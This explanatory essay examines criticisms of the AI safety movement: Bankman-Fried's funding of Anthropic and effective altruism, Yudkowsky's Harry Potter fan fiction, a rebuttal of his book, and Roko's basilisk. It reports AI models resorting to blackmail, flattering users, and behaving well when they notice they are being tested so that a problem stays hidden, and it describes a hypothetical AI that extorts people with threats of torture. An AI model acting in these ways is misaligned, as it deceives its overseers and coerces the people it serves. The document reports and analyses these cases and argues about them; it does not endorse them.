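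By September 2026, critics were using Bankman-Fried against Anthropic, and Strom's headline called him its "spiritual (and financial) godfather". He did put up most of the company's money in its early days, but "spiritual" is wrong because other people had already chosen its purpose when he invested. Buying shares does not make an investor the source of a company's ideas, and the Ford Foundation now owns shares too. Mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and by Grigera Naón's account a worry about powerful AI was part of what the two men had in common.

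On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama series about Bankman-Fried and his colleague Caroline Ellison. Scharpf discusses the two events together in a Fortune column.

### Whether EA's ethics led to the fraud

Scharpf writes that Bankman-Fried used effective altruism to justify a fraudulent business. The New Yorker article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* reports that some members of the movement feared the philosophy they shared with him might have led to his deceit.

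The best evidence for such a path is what he said about risk. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried, after a few caveats, was willing to play, even when Cowen asked about playing repeatedly. He was following expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But the chance that anything is left by then is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. The average stays above one only because there are 1,024 Earths in that rare case.

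Charity makes this way of thinking more tempting. A second billion dollars adds little to a rich person's comfort, so a selfish person has good reason not to bet the first. A donor loses most of that reason, because the second billion may buy nearly as many malaria nets as the first. Ellison, who had run Alameda, also testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried rejected rules such as not lying and not stealing, and thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. Someone who reasoned this way and rejected those rules would gamble with deposits if the average outcome looked favorable.

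That is the strongest version, and I would not call it silly, but it has gaps.

Reckless investors usually bet their own money or money that others have knowingly entrusted to them. Bankman-Fried also had to believe that he could take customers' deposits without asking. EA doesn't teach this, and MacAskill said at once that Bankman-Fried had betrayed the movement's values. He may not have been reasoning from ethics at all. Days after the collapse, he told a Vox reporter that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front. If so, EA gave him a good reputation, which is useful to a fraudster, but didn't give him a motive. Táíwò and Stein similarly write that his altruistic image helped to attract investors and probably distracted them from how his business worked.

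The calculation was also bad. An honest estimate would have counted the customers' losses and the damage to every cause he supported, and might well have shown that he should stop. But this defence of expected value depends on people being honest about the numbers they put in, and someone who wants to use the money will tend to underestimate his chances of being caught. Critics can fairly say that a movement that teaches people to calculate should also teach them when to follow a rule instead.

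The facts hold up reasonably well, and Bankman-Fried was certainly powerful. His ethics are relevant to who should manage other people's money, but not to whether AI is dangerous. People who want to slow AI down are refusing the bet in Cowen's game, because they think a better world isn't worth a substantial chance of losing this one. Bankman-Fried more closely resembles someone who builds superhuman AI while believing that it might kill everyone. That comparison is awkward for Anthropic, whose listing documents, as Scharpf notes, warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The rest of humanity hasn't agreed to the bet, but this objection to Anthropic would be just as strong if FTX had never existed.

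### Whether his money taints the research

Gebru's essay makes the best argument about the money, and it doesn't depend on the fraud. She writes that "research priorities follow the funding". For example, an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, advertised the Future Fund as its sponsor and offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum she had never seen in any academic discipline. She also describes grants for recruiting students on major campuses and classes on AI safety that EA chapters teach at universities such as Stanford. Young researchers notice where the prizes and jobs are, and some choose their topics accordingly.

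This would be a reasonable concern even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, and several of the other billionaires she lists could replace him in the argument. The concern is about which questions researchers ask, not whether their answers are right. If donors have paid for too much work on extinction and too little on the harm AI does now, someone should pay for more work on present harm. But other researchers can still repeat an experiment on a language model and see whether they get the same result. Funding matters more for claims that nobody can check this way, such as an expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

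Gebru goes further and blames EA money for a race to build harmful systems. Her evidence in 2022 was mixed. In her account, OpenAI's release of GPT-3 set off a race, but two of her main examples of harm are Meta's science model Galactica and StabilityAI's image generator, and she doesn't show that EA funded either. StabilityAI dismissed OpenAI's safety measures as "paternalistic", so it is unlikely that concern for AI safety was driving the company. Anthropic is a much better example, and has become a stronger one since she wrote. Bankman-Fried's $500 million helped turn a 40-person laboratory into a company that took in $17 billion in one quarter of 2026. Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger can reasonably count that as harm done by AI safety money.

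A cruder complaint is that the money was tainted by fraud. By Grigera Naón's account, Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' deposits for many other bets at the time of the Anthropic deal, so recipients of his money had reason to ask whose it was. The fraud gives his victims a claim on the money, but it doesn't make a paper on AI wrong. Cornell got more from the Future Fund than the Alignment Research Center did, and critics don't treat Bankman-Fried as a symbol of Cornell. To use the money as evidence about the research, they would need to show that a recipient knew about the fraud or changed its findings to please him.

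### Whether calls for AI rules repeat his lobbying

Strom likens Amodei's requests for AI rules to Bankman-Fried's campaign for cryptocurrency rules, and adds that Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party. He also reproduces a post that accuses Amodei of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly".

Part of this argument is sensible. A large company can afford lawyers, audits and licences that a startup can't, so it may welcome rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it. Asking for rules also makes an executive look responsible. Bankman-Fried looked responsible in Washington while he was misusing his customers' money, so politicians should not take a request for regulation as a sign of good character.

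FTX is an odd example to use against regulation, though. Its customers suffered because nobody outside the company was checking what happened to their deposits. A rule that kept those deposits away from the owner's trading firm would have protected them, even if the owner had lobbied for it with bad motives. The lesson is that legislators shouldn't let an industry's favorite executive write its rules.

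Strom also asserts that the two campaigns involve "largely the same group of people". To support this, he would need to name people who worked on both, since a shared link to EA is weak evidence. The explanation also covers only part of the field. Rules that favor large companies might make Amodei richer, but they would not benefit people like Elmore and Gebru, who also want rules for AI.

Bankman-Fried's lobbying was real and gives readers some reason to look hard at Amodei's motives, but they still have to read the proposals to judge them. A duty to report dangerous incidents might be a good idea even if Amodei profits from it.

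### What people knew before the collapse

The criticism that holds up best concerns EA's leaders, and one critic made part of it ten weeks before FTX went bankrupt. On 31 August 2022, a pseudonymous writer published an entry for a contest effective altruists were holding for criticism of their own movement. The writer argued that EA relied so heavily on very rich donors like Bankman-Fried that it had an incentive to adopt views that suited them. A scandal involving him would hurt the whole movement, so its members had a reason to protect his reputation and play down criticism of him, perhaps without noticing.

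The entry's main example was 80,000 Hours, the movement's career advice organization, which had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give. It mentioned his donations as achievements but never as a conflict of interest. The entry didn't win a prize, although one of the panelists drew attention to it. Its criticism didn't depend on hindsight or on knowing that he was a criminal.

One effective altruist answered on the forum that every source of money brings conflicts. Governments have their own interests, and a charity that relies on thousands of small donations will be tempted to favor projects that look good over ones that do good. This is true, so EA could not have avoided the problem entirely, but it could easily have disclosed the conflict. Táíwò and Stein want to go further and give the people charities are meant to help a say over the money.

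TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, drew on documents from the period and interviews with seven people. They described complaints from 2018 onwards that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of Alameda. Sources said that MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, repeatedly heard that he was untrustworthy, refused to adopt standard business practices and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, had also heard about his conduct. The sources said that the movement's leaders played down the warnings and took his money anyway. More than $33 million from the Future Fund went to organizations connected to MacAskill.

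These are the accounts of TIME's sources, not court findings. A former Alameda employee replied to them in *some comments on the recent ftx time article*. The employee, like others in the movement, had quit before FTX existed and so could not have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda. That is a good answer to the claim that EA's leaders knew about the theft, but a weaker one to the charge that they should have been more careful. They could have hesitated to make Bankman-Fried the movement's most celebrated donor without foreseeing a theft. The complaint about business practices also looks rather prescient given what Ray wrote when he took over FTX.

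Bankman-Fried also fooled Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, whose business is judging companies, so missing the fraud is weak evidence that effective altruists are unusually careless. Setting aside warnings from people who had worked with him is stronger evidence, especially if the investors never heard those warnings. The New Yorker article is about right that the leaders couldn't have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore the warnings.

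Táíwò and Stein argue more broadly that a cryptocurrency fraud was always far more likely than a "robot apocalypse", and that people who claim to manage remote risks had failed to manage an obvious one. This is a fair criticism of the leaders' judgement, and donors might reasonably trust them less with large sums in future. But it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk from AI, because overlooking a likely danger has no effect on the probability of a remote one.

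People in AI safety also don't share the blame equally. Those who heard the warnings controlled or advised the funds that paid for much of the field. A researcher who applied to one of those funds in 2022 hadn't heard the warnings and would have seen a famous donor whom the movement's most respected people had endorsed.

AI safety still depends on a few fortunes, even without Bankman-Fried's. A reader of the 2022 contest entry thought the same criticism applied to Dustin Moskovitz, whose wealth comes from Facebook. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes. If some of that money reaches the groups meant to judge whether Anthropic is safe, they will have the same reason to go easy on Anthropic that 80,000 Hours had to go easy on Bankman-Fried.

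## Harry Potter fan fiction as an argument against AI risk

Critics of AI safety can point to Bankman-Fried's crime. One of the facts they most like to mention about Eliezer Yudkowsky is that he spent five years writing a Harry Potter story, which is harmless by comparison.

### The story and its readers

Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free online, in instalments, between February 2010 and March 2015. It is fan fiction, an amateur work that borrows another author's characters. It has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*, though it covers only Harry's first year at school. Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and they raise him on science. At Hogwarts he investigates magic through experiments, including some with Draco Malfoy, who comes to doubt his prejudice against wizards from non-magical families. Readers learn some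 cognitive science, philosophy and scientific method from the story.

The plot is about magic, not computers. It perhaps comes closest to Yudkowsky's work on AI risk in a scene near the end, where Voldemort knows of prophecies that Harry will endanger the world and makes him swear a magical vow never to risk destroying it.

Yudkowsky wanted the story to bring people to rationalist ideas, and it did. In a survey of LessWrong users taken while the story was still coming out, 400 people (24.4%) said it had referred them to the site, and 55.7% had read all of it so far. In the LessWrong thread *how did you come to find lesswrong*, one user recalls reading Yudkowsky's essays and finding them important, but then closing the browser and forgetting about them. This user came back and read them properly only after reading the Harry Potter story.

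Yudkowsky also used the story to ask for donations to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops that draw on his work. The economist James Miller, who had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2012 that the story was an "excellent marketing strategy" for a warning that otherwise sounded like pseudoscience. Duncan's description of it as a "recruiting pipeline" is therefore fair.

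The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a list of grants recommended by the managers of this effective altruist fund, included $28,000 to give the book to winners of two mathematics olympiads for school students. A private donor paid before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided whether to approve the grant, so the fund never spent the money. One user of the movement's forum objected that nobody had shown this to be among the best ways to spend $28,000 on the long-term future. That was a good objection, and a much better one than laughing at the book's title, because the fund had promised donors that it would look for the best ways.

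A larger effort in Russia was unrelated to that grant. In 2018 Mikhail Samin started crowdfunding a printed Russian translation, and more than 7,000 people paid about $175,000. He printed 21,000 sets and sent some to libraries and olympiad winners. *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (Samin, 2025) describes a less organized recruiting effort than critics may imagine. Samin had contact details for 1,500 students and former students who had received the story, including more than 60 medalists from international contests in mathematics and computing. Almost nobody had written to them, because he and his colleagues were busy. Two former medalists replied to the post. One had got into AI safety partly through the story, and the other saw no value in giving it to future researchers.

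### What the joke implies

*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky's book in the British political magazine New Statesman, begins by noting that he had spent two decades influencing powerful people "through blogging and fanfiction". Watkins then gives the exact word count of the Harry Potter story, mentions an even longer one with sadomasochism in it, and judges that Yudkowsky is "not, however, a serious person". Greenwood complains that people across the AI companies are reading the same "Harry Potter-themed parables".

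In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult*, a thread on the social network Bluesky, the pseudonymous Gyges (2026) called the story possibly the most influential modern "religious text". The thread grew into a newsletter essay, published in October, in which Gyges writes that the field's "center is a sex cult started by a fan fiction author" and that the people involved "have to hide that".

A reader can take such a joke to mean that Yudkowsky has no credentials, that his ideas are fiction, that the people who believe him are fans, or that the field is concealing where it came from. Critics who make it don't have to say which they mean or defend any of them.

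### His credentials

Yudkowsky left school in the eighth grade because of poor health and never attended high school or college. His lack of training would be a reason to consult someone else if he asked readers to simply take his word on a technical question, such as how a neural network will behave as it grows.

Yudkowsky has published his arguments, and people with better credentials have found some of them worth discussing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his ideas about safe design in their undergraduate textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Nick Bostrom wrote a chapter with him on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge University Press handbook. Researchers with the training he lacks share some of his concern, so a critic who judges the arguments by credentials has to answer them too.

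The complaint is also selective. Gyges writes under a pseudonym, so readers can't check the writer's degree or job. Neither the pseudonym nor Yudkowsky's schooling makes their arguments wrong.

### His influence on AI companies

People in the AI industry do listen to Yudkowsky, despite the jokes about him, and Gyges argues this at length. The best evidence in the essay is a February 2023 post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

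Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he is a good source on why it exists, though his short post is not a full history. He may also have enjoyed crediting Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AGI, with speeding it up. He added that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Watkins leaves out the qualification and says Altman suggested that Yudkowsky deserves it.

Altman's account of DeepMind is second-hand. Gyges gives a more specific account, in which Yudkowsky introduced the founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. Altman's post supports the claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, but it doesn't mention an introduction.

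Gyges also points out that Yudkowsky and Elon Musk both attended two conferences in 2015, the year Musk co-founded OpenAI. This shows they had opportunities to talk, but not much more. Amodei also comes up in the September thread. In 2013 the blog of Yudkowsky's institute described Amodei as a member of the effective altruism community, and he and Yudkowsky argued about the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

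None of this shows that Yudkowsky is right. The founders of these companies seem to have accepted his view that superhuman AI was possible and would matter enormously, and then built what he now says will kill everyone. His own view changed over the same period. According to Watkins, he first wanted to build a superhuman AI himself, later thought that people could make a dangerous one safe, and has now given up on that. He may have changed his mind in response to evidence, but he was also badly wrong about a large question at least once.

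Yudkowsky's influence does make him a fair subject of scrutiny. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of a visit to Silicon Valley in which Yudkowsky appears as one of the "leading AI experts" Sanders had consulted. Voters are entitled to ask about a senator's advisers. They can examine Yudkowsky's forecasts, how he responds when he is wrong, and the policies he proposes, including those in his 2023 Time essay, which critics often quote.

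Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction is relevant to a few questions, such as how the rationalist community attracts bright teenagers or whether a charity spends its money well. But it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because AI models would behave much as they do now if he had written only journal articles.

As evidence of a "sex cult", Gyges cites an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. In September 2026 someone asked Roon why leading figures in AI rarely engage with arguments like Yudkowsky's. Roon answered that the rationalists were too deep in "their sex cult" to see how hard they had made it to take them seriously. In the same exchange he called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers and "a good man". Gyges thinks many people in AI hold both opinions. The exchange is decent evidence that people at OpenAI listen to Yudkowsky, but the "sex cult" remark is just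 an insult from someone whose employer is building what Yudkowsky wants to ban. Critics can investigate specific allegations of misconduct without bringing up Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

### Fiction, fans and secrecy

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, gives Watkins a better basis for calling Yudkowsky's ideas fiction than the Harry Potter story does. The book includes three chapters about an imaginary AI named Sable that kills people with engineered diseases. Watkins thinks these are the best chapters and calls the book "science-fiction as much as it is polemic".

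A story like Sable's can't be evidence, because its writers decide what happens. It can also mislead, because each detail makes the disaster easier to picture but adds one more thing that has to happen, which makes that exact disaster less likely. Readers should therefore be wary if the Sable chapters leave them more convinced.

A story can illustrate an argument that doesn't depend on it. S.K., a LessWrong commenter, reduces the book to a few claims that don't rely on its story: people can't see inside an AI well enough to know why it acts as it does, training gives it goals that only roughly resemble the intended ones, and a sufficiently capable AI with such goals would come into conflict with humanity and win. To discredit the book as fiction, a critic has to show that one of these claims is false. Watkins instead argues that Yudkowsky's real subject is his fear of death, citing the moving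 words Yudkowsky wrote when his younger brother died, and admits to being unable to say whether AI will kill everyone.

Duncan says that to outsiders the rationalists look like "a fandom with unusually dorky literary preferences". The survey partly supports this, since about a quarter of the forum's users had come through the story. An analysis of LessWrong survey answers compared users' scores on four test questions from CFAR. Those who had come through the story got 64% right, most other users got 66%, and users who dated from before LessWrong existed got 74%. The difference between 64% and 66% is too small to mean much, so it doesn't suggest that the story attracted gullible people or that it taught them to reason well.

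A better argument, suggested by the word "fandom", is that people who finish 660,000 words by Yudkowsky probably like how he thinks, so they were already more likely than other people to agree with him about AI. Agreement among a thousand of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who had never heard of him. Miller praised the story and shared Yudkowsky's views, but he made a related criticism. He thought it "profoundly arrogant" of Yudkowsky to assume that people who became more rational would come to agree with him.

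This is a reason to want checks from outside the circle. The editors of Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese translation of Duncan's September essay, summarize its remedies as compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside supervision. Those rules would be sensible for any small field, whether or not its members grew up reading Harry Potter fan fiction.

The charge of secrecy is the weakest of the four. Yudkowsky's authorship is public, the Long-Term Future Fund named the story in its published list of grants, and Altman praised Yudkowsky openly online. Gyges concedes that Yudkowsky's influence is public, and says that people find it easy to deny "not because it is hidden but because it seems so insane".

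Gyges makes a fair but smaller point that people who owe a lot to Yudkowsky's ideas often play this down, and that even core members like to call themselves "rationalist adjacent". If a researcher takes money or ideas from this circle and denies it to a legislator, the legislator should trust that researcher less. But Gyges would need to name the researcher and the denial. Many people in the field may not mention a Harry Potter story simply because it has nothing to do with their work on computer security.

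### Criticizing the book instead

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also treat Yudkowsky as AI safety's main representative. They founded Mechanize to automate work with AI, and they begin by noting that their critics expect this to destroy the world. They write that AI safety has no standard argument for them to answer, but that it does have "a central figure". They then discuss Yudkowsky's book, but not his private life or his fan fiction.

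Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation of today's AI could count against the book's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. When Barnett and colleagues looked for evidence in the chapter that makes this case, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but practically no research on real systems.

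The book's online appendix lists real cases, such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, a version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler" and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behavior is bad but recognizably human. They add that it is rare and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behavior reveals little, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plan to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. However, people know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, and they have no such experience with superhuman AI, which weakens the comparison.

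The objection is stronger against the way Yudkowsky and Soares use their examples. Suppose testers would have an 80% chance of catching a model attempting blackmail if the alien theory were true, and a 40% chance if it were false. Catching one would then favor the theory by two to one. Catching none would count against it by three to one, because the chance of that result would be 20% if the theory were true and 60% if it were false. Anyone who cites the blackmail as support for the theory has to accept that good behavior would have been at least weak evidence against it.

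In a point-by-point response to the essay, S.K. disputes that the bad behavior is all human. One version of ChatGPT developed an obsession with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit, which is hard to explain as an ordinary human drive. S.K. also argues that human drives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. S.K. thought that no existing model could take over, so a model with bad goals would have had nothing to gain by plotting to. If that is right, both theories predicted that there would be no plots in 2025, and their absence doesn't favor either theory.

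A commenter on the EA Forum replied more generally that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them in advance, and that "there's no empirical evidence" doesn't answer a logical argument. This is true, but a logical argument needs premises, and the claim that training produces alien goals is a premise about how real machines work. Experiments on weaker systems should provide some evidence about it.

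Much of the disagreement is about whether people will get more than one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to win a fight, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI that would win. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. Microsoft is their example of something nobody can easily switch off but that can't take over the world. If AIs spend years at that level, engineers can find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes.

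S.K. points out that AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. A model that notices may behave well during the test, and engineers may then believe they have fixed a problem when they have only taught the model to hide it. Researchers can study this by checking whether models behave differently when the models believe nobody is watching.

Barnett and colleagues do criticize Yudkowsky himself. They write that he and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily companies could make them friendly, and have since claimed that the new evidence fits their theory. This is a fair use of their record because the predictions concern the subject in dispute. Barnett and colleagues also call the book's methods closer to theology than to science, which sounds like Gyges's "religious text". But they explain that they mean long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that nobody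 can observe, and they say it would be unfair to dismiss the two men as religious leaders.

Barnett and colleagues have a financial interest in being right, which is a reason for caution, but readers can check their argument against the book. S.K. could answer it line by line, which would be hard to do with a joke about Hogwarts.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, they have refuted only one book. Many people in AI safety already reject the book's near-certainty, and Evan Hubinger's odds of more than one in ten don't depend on the book being correct. Barnett and colleagues also take some risks seriously, such as models that flatter their users or cheat to score well in training.

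## Roko's basilisk and what it is said to prove

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started the year before. In it, a future AI tortures people for not having helped to build it. Critics of AI safety cite it as evidence that people in the field believe absurd things, or that their warnings come from fear of this AI. Yudkowsky didn't write the argument and thought it was wrong, but he banned discussion of it for five years, which made it famous.

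The basilisk of legend kills with a glance. In 1988 the science fiction writer David Langford used the word for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it. On LessWrong it came to mean any information that harms the people who learn it.

### How the threat would work

Roko started from an AI that Yudkowsky hoped someone would build, one far more intelligent than people that would pursue what humanity really values. The torturer in the story is therefore the good AI, the one we get if everything goes right. The argument has six steps:

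1. Such an AI would save many lives. About 150,000 people die every day, so every day of delay is costly.
2. It would therefore want people in the past to have done more to bring it about.
3. It might adopt a policy of punishing everyone who knew about the risk of human extinction but didn't give all their spare income to reducing it.
4. People alive today can foresee this policy, and fear of it will make some of them give more.
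5. Many of the people it wants to punish will be dead by then, so the AI would torture simulations of them. This is frightening only to someone who thinks that a perfect copy of them would be them.
6. The policy can't influence people who have never thought of it, so the AI has a reason to punish only those who have. Reading the argument puts the reader in danger.

The fourth step is strange because the future can't cause anything in the present. LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko’s basilisk*, explains how Roko got around this with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about two players who can each cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends it. Two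 players who follow the theory therefore get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

Now suppose you are playing against an exact copy of yourself. The copy will do whatever you do, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each. Cooperating looks better, even though your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory that takes this kind of connection between choices into account. Two players who each know the other uses it can cooperate even if they live centuries apart.

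Roko noticed that blackmail might work the same way. Suppose Alice has read the source code of Bob, a program that someone will run long after her death. The code makes Bob do things Alice would hate unless she leaves him a large sum of money, so she has a reason to pay even though Bob doesn't exist yet. In Roko's argument, the AI is in Bob's position, and anyone who thinks about it in enough detail is in Alice's.

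Roko thought that researchers should replace Yudkowsky's design with one that couldn't threaten the people trying to help. He didn't conclude that people should pay. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) describes another user telling Roko that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, not donations. Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He also suggested that nervous donors could escape the threat cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and promising the winnings to AI research, on the theory that the ticket wins in some parallel universe.

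### Why the threat fails

The AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment, because by the time it exists, people have either given the money or not. Torturing a simulation can't change that, and it uses resources the AI could put to other uses.

Someone who accepts timeless decision theory can reply that the AI might carry out the punishment anyway, as an honest person keeps a promise after getting what they wanted. But an AI that only let people believe in the punishment would collect the same donations without having to punish anyone. People therefore have reason to fear the threat only if they can tell an AI that would carry it out from one that is bluffing. Alice could tell which kind Bob was because she had read his code, but nobody has read the code of a superhuman AI that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves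 up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

People can also make the threat unprofitable by ignoring it. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who hear it give in, that each of them is worth *g* to the AI, and that punishing each person who refuses costs it *c*. The policy is then worth

*qg* − (1 − *q*)*c*

per person. If nobody gives in, *q* is zero and the AI loses *c* every time. An AI that can predict this has no reason to make the threat. Yudkowsky said much the same in his first reply to Roko, though LessWrong's wiki admits that nobody has yet worked out a complete decision theory in which to prove it.

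The argument also depends on many doubtful premises. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki, lists a dozen, including that the AI could accurately reconstruct a long-dead person and would have no better use for the computing power. But low odds may not reassure someone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm, which is roughly how Pascal argued for believing in God. Philosophers' reply to Pascal is a better answer. For every AI that tortures people who didn't help, we can imagine another that tortures people who did, and there's no reason to think one is much more likely than the other. Roko himself made this objection in 2020.

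### The post, the ban and the legend

Roko was a respected user of the forum and an intern at Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI. People there had already been discussing this kind of blackmail. His post of 23 July 2010 used so much jargon that an outsider could hardly have followed it. He mentioned that one person at the institute had been worried enough to have nightmares.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because that was the only thing that could give them a motive. Within four hours, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case".

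Roko deleted all his other posts and left. He later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Moderators kept removing comments about the basilisk for years. In protest, one user threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time they censored a post, by sending right-wing bloggers emails that might help some harmful regulation pass.

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, with the comment "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong's users couldn't discuss the subject on their own site, so RationalWiki became the main source. In June 2014 a MetaFilter post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), repeated RationalWiki's wording about "serious psychological distress". A month later Slate published David Auerbach's article "The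 Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

After that the basilisk reached people with no interest in decision theory. The singer Grimes put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video. Three years later Elon Musk thought of the same pun, found that she had already used it, and started dating her. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explained the idea to people who had heard of it through celebrity news.

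The story changed as it spread. Roko had reported that one person had nightmares, while Slate reported Yudkowsky as saying that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. The deletion notice does mention "some readers", so the plural has some basis. RationalWiki described the basilisk as an argument people used to get others to donate, and other outlets then told their readers that Roko wanted everyone to appease the AI, though he had argued for nearly the opposite. Bensinger points out that none of them gave an example of anyone using the argument to get donations.

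Yudkowsky explained the deletion at length on Reddit in 2014, and has called it "a huge mistake". He says he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly posted it online. He says he never thought Roko's version was right, but he feared that some variant might work and thought readers had nothing to gain from learning about it.

Yudkowsky's 2010 reply mostly fits this account. In it, he tells people to ignore all such blackmail and doubts that anyone knows enough to be at risk. But he also warns that Roko may have given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Yudkowsky did not believe in the basilisk, but he was afraid of something like it, at least for a while, and critics are entitled to find that odd.

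### How many people believed it

The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) covers a survey that ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and had 3,083 respondents, though only about half of them answered most of the questions on the basilisk. The organizers asked a series of basilisk questions because they thought one or two would leave too much room for speculation.

| Question | Answers | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
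|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know what Roko's Basilisk thought experiment is? | 2,077 | 73.2% | 7.6% | 19.2% |
| Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct? | 1,469 | 5.1% | 23.1% | 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk? | 1,606 | 8.8% | 11.8% | 79.4% |
| Are you currently worrying about the Basilisk? | 1,611 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 94.5% |

The qualified answers in the first row come from people who had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. Those in the second row come from people who thought the argument was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Those in the last two rows come from people who said they worry about everything.

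Seventy-five people said that the argument was correct. That may be too many, because a few people in any survey will agree to anything, and the organizers regretted not having checked for this with an absurd question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. Eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the basilisk was. The 23.1% who said that the conclusions don't apply were rejecting the threat, though a hostile reader could add them and arrive at 28%.

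Answers to another survey question support the critics slightly more. Just over half of respondents said thought experiments like the basilisk are not dangerous, and the most common worry was that they make everyone involved look foolish. But about 13% chose an answer that included danger "for decision theory reasons", the kind Yudkowsky had feared.

The basilisk did distress some people, but not many. Of the roughly 1,500 people who said how long they had ever worried about it, 25 said a week or more, including six who said at least nine months. RationalWiki's editors also received emails from frightened LessWrong readers.

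Some critics suspect that MIRI profits from this fear. Survey respondents who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, but they may have been more worried about AI in general. They made up about 5% of respondents and gave $6,601, about 5% of the total donations reported.

The survey has limits. It was voluntary, came six years after the post, and covered a scattered community in which only 13% still read LessWrong regularly. It also wasn't a survey of AI safety researchers. Some people near the field have taken the idea seriously. RationalWiki quotes a former advocacy director of MIRI who said in 2013 that people were foolish not to, and the idea preoccupied the founder of the Zizians, a small breakaway sect. But nobody seems to have shown that it was ever a common belief. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), by a blogger who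 finds the idea absurd, concedes that it's unclear how seriously anyone took it and that it is now mostly a meme for mocking LessWrong.

### The basilisk as an explanation of AI warnings

Defector published Albert Burneko's column *What If We Could Have A Future?* on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The column begins with the basilisk, which Burneko calls "popular among a certain set: hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". He then turns to the warnings from Coxon and Evan Hubinger that AI could kill everyone.

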